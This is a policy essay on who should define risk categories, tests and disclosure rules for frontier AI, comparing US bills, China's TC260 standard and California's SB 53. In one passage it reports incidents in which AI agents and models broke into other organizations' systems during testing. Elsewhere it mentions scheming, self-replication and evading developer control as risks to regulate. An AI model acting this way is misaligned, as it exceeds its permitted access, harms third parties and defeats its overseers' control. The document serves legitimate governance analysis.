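# Who sets risk categories, evaluations and disclosure templates for frontier AI models

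## What has to be decided, and who could decide it

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described them as models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its first example was a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities, so the paper suggested that regulators start with a crude filter, the amount of computing power used in training. Legal definitions now usually use this filter too.

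The filter only determines which models a law covers. Somebody still has to decide which dangers developers must look for, which tests count as evidence about those dangers, and how developers report what they find. The government, the developers or government-licensed private assessors could decide, or a regulator could negotiate a code with industry and other parties. In Europe the regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Bills in the US Congress propose a comparable regulator inside the Commerce Department.

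### The decisions behind a safety claim

A developer that calls a model safe enough to release is relying on several decisions. Someone chose a risk category, which is a named kind of harm such as cyberattack or biological weapons. Someone narrowed the category to a threat scenario, which specifies who the attacker is, what skills they start with and what they are trying to do. Someone picked an evaluation, which tests what the model can do or tends to do, and someone set the threshold, which is the result at which a safeguard or a decision becomes necessary. Someone also decided how much of this to disclose.

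At present, the developer usually makes these decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one underlying model with two levels of safeguards) describes a case in which one company made nearly all of them. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to make a novel one. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, brought in some outside testers, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model was past CB-1 but short of CB-2.

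So the same model is above one threshold and below another. If the company had written only the CB-2 scenario, it could have reported that the model was below its threshold. Outsiders can review such a finding, as MCNAIR did in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, but MCNAIR had only the public evidence and was applying a threshold that the company had set.

Small differences in wording can change which models a risk category covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that puts a model in the top risk tier only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the developer's own threat scenarios. On a natural reading, a model would stay out of that tier if a competitor's model already gave attackers at least as much help, however much that was.

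The same body need not make all of these decisions, and existing laws already divide some of them. California's SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier AI, requires thresholds but leaves developers to specify them, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Under the AI Act, developers evaluate their own models, while a separate article provides for evaluations by the AI Office and third parties. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes that an independent body write standards for both kinds of evaluation.

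Evaluation has three steps: designing the test, running it and interpreting the result. For the design step, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues set out four arrangements in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*: a government AI safety institute does it alone, the institute works with contractors, a funder pays third parties to do it independently, or the AI company does it. A government institute can use classified information about real weapons and has no product to protect, but this option is expensive. A company has the expertise and the model, but also an interest in a favorable result. Third parties share that interest if they depend on contracts from the companies they test. Thurnherr and colleagues also point out that the three steps overlap. Working out how to draw a particular ability out of a particular model can take as much access as running the finished test, so giving the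 design work to outsiders would achieve little if they couldn't use the model.

Developers hold the data, logs and models, so in practice they largely control what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays, what the public sees and how people read the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and that neither side typically publishes its threat models in much detail. Written policy has done little to change this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of the 136 provisions it examined and independent third-party assessment in 30, with some provisions allowing either.

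### How specific, and specified by whom

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) separates the question of how specific a requirement should be from the question of who should supply the specifics. People in this debate often conflate the two.

Schuett and colleagues start from an old distinction in regulation between principles and rules. A requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle, and a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. For tests of AI models, the corresponding terms are a flexible standard, which states an aim such as adequate assessment and leaves the method to the developer, and a prescribed standard, which fixes which test to run and how. Rules let a company know in advance what will count as compliance, and they are cheaper to enforce. They also go out of date, apply to cases they were never meant for, and encourage companies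 to meet the wording without serving the purpose. Principles last longer, and a lawmaker can write one before anybody knows what good practice looks like. However, the regulator then has to judge case by case, and the company has to guess how it will judge. Most real requirements fall somewhere between the two, and one law can mix them.

Detailed requirements make more sense when people understand the risk well, when it is clear what behavior would reduce it, when legal certainty matters a lot, and when companies' incentives diverge from the public interest, since a company with bad incentives will read a vague duty in its own favor. The legislature, the regulator or the bodies that write voluntary standards could write the detail. The choice among them depends on which has the expertise and information, how often the text will need updating and how hard updating is for that body, whether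 its incentives match the aim, and whether the level above can supervise it. If none of the three is suited to writing the detail, the text stays abstract and the developer supplies the content by default.

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices. They concluded that requirements for model evaluations should stay abstract at every level, including in voluntary standards. The science was new and changing quickly, and much depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, extra training or repeated attempts. Developers have the staff and know which techniques work on their own models. A law might still name the types of capability to test, require independent involvement and require that results inform release decisions, but it should not set a detailed testing regime.

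They reached the opposite conclusion about reporting. Governments know fairly well what categories of information they want, practices such as model cards (short public descriptions of a model) are already common, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information. Regulators also routinely collect information. So reporting duties should be quite specific, and the regulator can write them.

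Divergent incentives count in favor of specific reporting duties, yet the same incentives do not lead to specific testing duties. Schuett and colleagues concede that, for the regime as a whole, incentives are a reason both for and against specific rules, because companies that can't be trusted with discretion are also the most likely to game a rule. The case for letting developers choose their own tests therefore rests mainly on who has the expertise to do the testing.

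They are open about what else it rests on, and name seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
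- Frontier developers are rich enough to live with legal uncertainty.

If any of these fails, they accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable. The proposal pairs flexible standards with close oversight (they suggest that some regulators might sit permanently in developers' offices) and an urgent build-up of regulatory staff. The regime should then become more rule-based as good practice settles. US nuclear regulation moved in the other direction, from detailed rules toward principles. But nuclear technology came out of the military, and its regulators, unlike AI regulators, began with more relevant expertise than the industry had.

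### One duty written three ways

A legislature could choose among three levels of detail when writing a duty to assess whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The wordings below are illustrative and do not come from any statute.

| Form | Wording | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Broad principle | The developer must adequately assess severe risks from its models. | Everything from the risk category onward |
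| Named risk, free method | The developer must assess whether the model materially helps a person without expert training to make a biological weapon, and explain its method. | The details of the scenario, the comparison, the test and the threshold |
| Fixed test with a pass mark | The developer must run the Virology Capabilities Test. If the model scores above 22.1%, the developer may not release it without approved safeguards. | How hard to try when running the test |

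The broad principle is the most adaptable. It covers dangers nobody had thought of when the law passed, and it lets a developer drop a test as soon as it stops being informative. But the developer cannot be certain what the regulator will accept, and comparing companies is nearly impossible. One might study novices, another only expert teams, and a third might decide that biology is not among its severe risks.

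A rule that names the risk to be tested can stay the same when testing techniques change, but different tests of that risk can give different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the internet group, which is not a significant difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested models of the same generation, but their novices worked only at computers, on eight sets of biology problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times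 more accurate than those with the internet alone.

A developer could comply by running either the laboratory trial, which would look reassuring, or the computer study, which would look alarming. The results probably do not conflict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares them and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical lab work. But a developer that can choose its method can choose which of these two kinds of help to measure.

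It also lets the developer pick the comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether its model helps a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than another AI model, Kimi K3, does. That is a reasonable way to study what one more release adds, but it is a different question from the one in the two studies above, since a model could help a novice only slightly more than Kimi K3 does and far more than a search engine does. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the help available to a novice keeps growing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use varying baselines.

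Using the expert average on a fixed test as the pass mark gives a developer near-complete certainty and puts all models on one scale, but the mark soon stops being useful, because it can't separate the leading models once they all pass. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, is a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives the expert average as 22.1%, for virologists answering within their own specialties with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, almost double that. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the best score on the text-only part of the test more than quadrupled across 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. A high score also doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, given the results of the laboratory trial. In METR's *Five lessons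 from AI biology RCT* (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator who helped run the trial argues that such benchmarks helped rule out risk when models scored below experts, but can no longer do that on their own.

A lawmaker could prescribe the laboratory trial instead. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The pass mark would also be hard to set. If a model passes when the trial finds no statistically significant benefit, the trial by Hong and colleagues gives a clear pass. If the trial must rule out a doubling of the success rate, the model would fail on the same data. Only 4 of 77 people finished in one group and 5 of 76 in the other, and with so few successes the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The "no significant benefit" rule also gives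 developers a reason to run small trials, which seldom find significant effects.

A prescribed trial needs much more than a number. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them from Amazon, tried to specify the rest in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. For biology, their novice has completed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the field. The attack must aim at 100 casualties or more, the comparison group gets public tools such as internet search, and expert graders do not know which group wrote a plan. Their study of written attack plans shows why the decision rule has to come first. The model gave expert-level instruction across the weapon types on one measure, but when the researchers measured added help over public tools, they confirmed a material effect only for radiological weapons. A threshold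 on instruction quality would therefore have produced a different verdict on the same model than a threshold on added help.

Even when a test is prescribed, the score depends on elicitation, meaning how well the operator draws out what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. A developer that makes a half-hearted attempt at a prescribed test gets a lower score and an easier release. This supports the worry of Schuett and colleagues about outsiders writing the method. Their assumption that developers are best placed to improve safety practices fits this example less well, at least for test design. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, both nonprofits, published the virology test, the research group Active Site led the laboratory trial, and researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio led the computer study. A law could therefore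 leave test design to outsiders and still make the developer responsible for drawing out its own model's best performance.

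## The case for government-set risk categories and tests

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the US Senate about the AI legislation it was preparing (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that published the letter. They say any law must, at a minimum, give "the government, not AI companies," the job of writing binding safety rules for the most advanced systems. They also want mandatory independent audits and a federal law that lets states go further.

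Much of the signatories' argument is about transparency. They say AI companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether a company is keeping its own safety commitments. The signatories welcome the voluntary promises of more openness that leading developers had recently made, but say these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

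Members of Congress have made the same case by pointing to conflict of interest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes the California Democrat: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) points to social media, where the senator thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. That comparison is a reason to legislate, but it doesn't establish who should write a test for biological risk.

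Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several of the incidents behind the letter. A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure provider. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems, and Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Anthropic and Google were still testing the models when these incidents happened, which is a problem for any law whose duties begin at release. The signatories therefore ask for models to be examined before a company deploys them internally, as well as before it sells access. The incidents do not show that a test written by the government would have worked better.

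Another argument for a common standard is that companies can judge similar models differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one developer's top risk tier depends on the word "uniquely". *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that Meta's framework requires safeguards only when a model has every one of the "enabling capabilities" that a threat scenario needs, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act on partial signs. Suppose an attack has four difficult steps and a model can help with three of them. A developer that follows the all-steps rule would not yet add safeguards, while one that acts on partial signs would add them to a model that is no more dangerous.

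A shared threshold would fix this no matter who wrote it, so the example doesn't prove that a government must write it. A trade association could, but companies could ignore its threshold, and those with the weakest thresholds of their own have the most reason to do so.

Governments also know things that companies don't. In *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, the Senate Commerce Committee reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, its top Democrat, argued at a hearing that federal agencies must lead the testing of frontier models, drawing on the National Laboratories and on experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security. Thurnherr and colleagues had also counted classified information among a government institute's advantages. This advantage is clearest for nuclear weapons, where a realistic test of whether a model helps an attacker depends on facts the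 government keeps secret. It is much weaker for loss of control, because the developers have the unreleased models and the logs of what those models did.

The small number of companies also strengthens the case. Regulators in many industries have to delegate because they supervise thousands of firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that at this scale, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry, which would first have to be built.

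All of this concerns who should set the standard. How detailed the standard should be is a separate question, as Schuett and colleagues insist, and the letter does not answer it. A mandatory, enforceable federal rule that developers "adequately assess severe risks" would still let each company choose its own tests. The bills in Congress have to be more specific.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on November 19, 2026. The text followed on December 2 as a discussion draft, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the bill with two rival bills and judged it the strongest.

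The government would write the safety standards that models have to meet. This includes deciding which dangers the standards cover, so developers would also lose the final say over risk categories. Developers would still write documents of their own, since the announcement from Jacobs's office mentions mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports. A framework is a developer's account of how it manages severe risks, and that account would have to meet the government's standards.

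Government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. This answers Thurnherr and colleagues' objection to giving the work to outsiders, which was that design and testing need close access to the model. Evaluators on site can try different prompts and tools, watch what the developer's staff do to get good results, and notice if the developer seems to be putting little effort into the official test run. Schuett and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement, with regulators sitting permanently in developers' offices, but they wanted those regulators to judge the developer's methods against a flexible standard.

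The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also propose civil penalties for violations and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability matters because any list of risks is incomplete, and a test can only catch the dangers it was designed to find. A company that has to pay for unforeseen damage has a reason to look further. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that the other duties in a different proposal would have real force only if developers were liable for severe harms and had no general exemption. It also called liability the hardest part of that proposal to define.

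The draft bill goes beyond testing finished models. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also demand a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as giving it the power to ban fully automated AI research. Under the wording they quote, companies would specify the limits, so even this bill may let developers set important numbers, at least at first.

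Timing is its main weakness. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if the bill became law on January 1, 2027, most of its testing regime would start in July 2028. New models had already made the laboratory trial of novices out of date before it finished. A regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, and a rushed pass mark could be worse than none. But during those 18 months the Secretary would have the power to halt a model and presumably no finished standard for deciding when to use it, so early decisions would depend on the Secretary's own judgment.

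The bill has one Republican backer and isn't close to passing. Beyer said at the outline stage that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the details could change.

### Approval before release, and testing without a pass mark

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Like the SAFE AI Act, it would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department in charge of an evaluation regime, but private assessors called independent verification organizations would do the testing. Such organizations would also do the testing under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards.

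Requiring approval changes what happens when the regulator is slow or unsure. A power to block has an effect only when an official uses it and is ready to defend the decision. Under a licensing rule, the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. This default is more cautious when a model is dangerous, but more expensive when it is harmless. An agency with too few staff may also start to approve models it has barely examined, under pressure from five rich companies waiting for a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that this kind of approval requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

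The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act takes almost the opposite approach. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025, more than a year before the other bills, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, backed it. In September 2026 the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

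The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program. Every developer of an advanced AI system would have to take part and, on request, hand over material that could include code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The department would offer standardized, classified tests. Its red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors, and its methods for getting around a model's safeguards would have to match or exceed those expected in the real world. The bill therefore makes the government responsible for elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do, which few proposals do. Outside assessments would happen only "to the extent feasible".

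Under the bill, a developer that didn't participate or supply the required information could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill attaches no penalty to a bad result, so a developer that cooperated fully could get a formal report identifying serious risks and release the system the next day. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis, therefore describes the bill as making developers disclose information before deployment and using that information in recommendations for Congress.

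Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, based on the test results and covering standards, certification and licensing. The plan would have to address weaponization, self-replication, scheming (deceiving the people who design or run a system), autonomous decision-making and automated AI development. The Secretary would have to update it every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. So Congress would name the dangers, the Energy Department would design the tests, and Congress would decide later what should happen when a system fails.

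Testing models before setting a binding pass mark has some merit. A statute that had taken its pass mark from the Virology Capabilities Test would by now have an outdated one. A government that has tested several generations of models is more likely to choose a mark that lasts. But binding requirements would take effect no sooner than under the SAFE AI Act, and probably later, because Congress would have to pass another law after nearly a year of testing. In the meantime, the public would have to take most of the testing on trust, since the tests are classified.

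The bill also has a gap that the 2026 incidents exposed. It defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a model that breaks into another company's servers during testing has not been deployed. The duty to take part in the program can start earlier, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin a training run. But the ban would apply only when the developer let others use the system. The SAFE AI Act, which includes testing before internal deployment, comes closer to what the coalition asked for.

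### China's prescribed test

None of the American bills contains an actual test, but China has one in use. In February 2024 TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. Both are formally recommendations, but they supply the content of the security assessment that providers of public-facing services submit to the authorities. The figures below come from the 2024 text.

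The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The two largest cover content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and content that discriminates by ethnicity, belief, sex and other traits. Two others cover commercial violations, such as breaches of intellectual property rights, and violations of individual rights, such as privacy. The last covers inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses, including medical information. A provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with a minimum for each, and refresh it about once a month. It also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the service should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

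| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by keywords or a classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from the main bank | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

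This is about as prescriptive as a test can get. A provider knows what it has to do, an official can check the arithmetic, and two companies' results are at least in the same form. The last row is sensible, and is evidently meant to stop a company from passing by building a service that refuses nearly everything. The questions in that bank cover subjects such as China's political system, history and customs, where an anxious provider would be most tempted to block too much.

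Even so, the provider writes the questions, while the standard sets how many there must be and which risks they must cover. The provider may run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. A random sample of 1,000 questions estimates the share of acceptable answers to within about two percentage points, but only for that company's own question bank, so two companies could both score 93% on banks of very different difficulty. A regulator that wanted comparable scores would have to write the questions too, or at least add some that the provider had never seen.

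The test measures whether a service gives acceptable answers to single questions of a known kind. It gives little evidence of what the model could do for a determined attacker with better prompts, several attempts or software tools. If a company publishes a model's weights, users can train the refusals out of it, which makes the earlier pass irrelevant. Under the text, providers should also pay attention to long-term dangers, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The text includes no question bank or pass mark for any of these.

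The 90% pass mark would make no sense for catastrophic risks anyway, because it allows one answer in ten to be unacceptable. That rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but not for usable advice on making a pathogen. A stricter mark would not fully solve the problem. Even a service that gave 1,000 acceptable answers out of 1,000 could, at 95% confidence, have a true failure rate of nearly 0.3%, or about 3,000 bad answers in a million similar requests. Sampling of this kind suits frequent harms of limited size, but for rare and severe harms a regulator needs to know whether the model has the dangerous ability and how well its safeguards hold up under attack.

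China's standard shows that a government can write a detailed test for ordinary content and get companies to use it. But it is weak evidence that a government could do the same for the risks the coalition is worried about, because the standard gives only general advice on those.

### Federal reviews since June 2026

The United States has meanwhile begun to review frontier models without a statute. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order, number 14409, also created a classified government assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. It called for a framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before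 release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

The reviews soon looked less voluntary. Lawfare reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's approach.

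Nobody outside the government can check how it reaches these decisions. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that advocacy groups have asked the White House for transparency about the framework. In early November, however, the administration was refusing to release information on it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). In early December a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors will do some of the checking, but developers and the public can't tell from the instruction what result would stop a release.

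This example is uncomfortable for supporters of government-set tests because the criteria are unpublished, and several of the benefits people expect from a prescribed standard come from publishing it. The government is deciding, as supporters asked, and it is independent of the companies' commercial interests and can use classified knowledge of real threats. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't design a model to meet them or predict whether a release will go ahead. Nor can it easily show that the reviewers made a mistake or treated a competitor more leniently. Outside scientists can't identify a misplaced threshold, as they could with the numbers in the Chinese standard. A state legislature that wants to know whether federal review already covers biological risk can't find out.

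In Schuett and colleagues' terms, an unpublished criterion works like a very broad principle. It leaves developers with the uncertainty of a flexible standard but not the freedom, because the government can still take the model off the market. The coalition's complaint about companies, that outsiders can't tell whether they are following their own rules, also applies to a government that doesn't publish its criteria. An administration might also want to help a favored company or punish one that criticized it, and published criteria would make either harder to do unnoticed.

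There is good reason to keep test questions secret, since publishing a test that contains real details of how to build a weapon would be dangerous, and developers could train a model on any questions they had seen in advance. The government could still publish the list of risks, the kind of attacker it has in mind, the level of added help that would count as too much, and what happens to a model that exceeds it. Examination boards do this when they publish a syllabus but keep the exam paper sealed. If a few parts of a threat scenario had to remain classified, the government could give the developer its reasons privately and let a court or a congressional committee review them.

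The Risk Evaluation Act would do some of this. Its tests would be classified, but participating companies would receive a formal report on the risks found, and Congress would receive a yearly plan that draws on the results. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has a fellowship project on a narrower change to the June order, which would add independent assessment and published criteria for "trusted partners". Neither proposal would give the public a full explanation of why a model was on sale, but both would limit what officials could do without giving reasons.

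### Senator Cantwell's framework and the problem of state laws

In March 2026, Cantwell said the country needed a federal standard that "sustains innovation" while giving people real assurance that AI is safe and reliable, according to a statement obtained by AI & Tech Brief (*Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026). On October 7, the senator followed with a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

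Two days later the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a response, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. Londono (2026) thinks a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it preempts state law, replacing the states' own rules on the subject. Londono argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state regulations is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

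The objection is especially strong against prescribed tests, because developers gain more from a single set of rules when the rules are detailed. A company can send much the same safety report to ten states at little extra cost, but running ten different laboratory trials would be much harder if each were as slow and expensive as the one on novices. States might also choose incompatible thresholds, making a model lawful in Nevada and unlawful in California for reasons unrelated to its users in either state.

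The coalition had taken the opposing position in its letter three weeks earlier, saying that Congress should set a strong floor and should not remove strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor too, and Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says it lets Utah and other states set their own safeguards. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. As recently as June, a draft by Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years.

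Whether preemption is a good trade depends a lot on what the federal law contains. If Congress enacted binding standards with competent testing, separate state tests would lose most of their value, and Londono's argument would be fairly persuasive. If it overrode the states but only required developers to publish a framework, developers would have the uniform rules they want, but nobody would have set a test. Preemption also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a federal test went out of date, no state could require a better one until Congress or the agency replaced it.

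One compromise would be to preempt state tests only for risks on which a federal standard is already in force. Developers would then face a single test for, say, help with biological weapons, and states could still act on risks the federal regulator had not yet covered. The compromise would also give companies that want uniform rules a reason to help the regulator finish its standards quickly. However, it would require a public list of the risks the federal government tests for, which the current reviews have not produced.

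## The case for developer-set methods that the government checks

California's SB 53 lists the dangers that frontier developers must look for but lets them choose how. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to putting the law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement as a way to act before anyone knows which rules would work.

Supporters of this approach argue that because AI changes so quickly, a government that regulates early may lock in ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They propose that developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and that public bodies verify their claims. Legislators can then write later rules with a better idea of what works.

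The approach grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess their models and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, subject to outside audits. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Newsom's veto message stressed the evidence dilemma. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then proposed a "trust but verify" approach, and Newsom signed SB 53 about three months later.

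*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the chief task of a frontier AI regime, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

The Virology Capabilities Test supports one part of the case for developer-set methods, the argument against setting rules early, because models outgrew the test so quickly. It does not support the argument about developers' expertise in test design, because outsiders built it. The claim about evidence depends on what the statute requires developers to disclose and whether it lets any official check those disclosures.

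(Several contributors to the Carnegie report have changed jobs since working on it. One of its writers is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer is at the California office that receives developers' reports. This doesn't count against the argument, but it does show how few people have the expertise that both sides need.)

### SB 53 step by step

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the previous year.

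The Legislature chose the risks itself. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
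- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, the part of this definition about cyberattacks doesn't cover a criminal gang that directs a model through every step of an attack on a hospital network, however much damage the gang does. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion applies if the same instructions are in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. That is stricter than the "uniquely enable" wording in one developer's framework. A developer may still use a rival's model as the baseline when it sets its own thresholds, because the statute leaves those to the developer.

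Each large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include safeguards, the decision to deploy, the security of model weights, risks from the company's internal use of its models, and how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Act doesn't prescribe any tests or threshold levels, and it requires a developer to hold back a model that crosses a threshold only if the developer's own framework does. Another subject is the use of third parties to assess risks, which a company could presumably address by explaining that it seldom uses them.

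The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore weaken its commitments, as long as it does so publicly.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must include basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. The Act doesn't specify how long a summary must be or how much it must reveal about how the developer ran a test. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify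 the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

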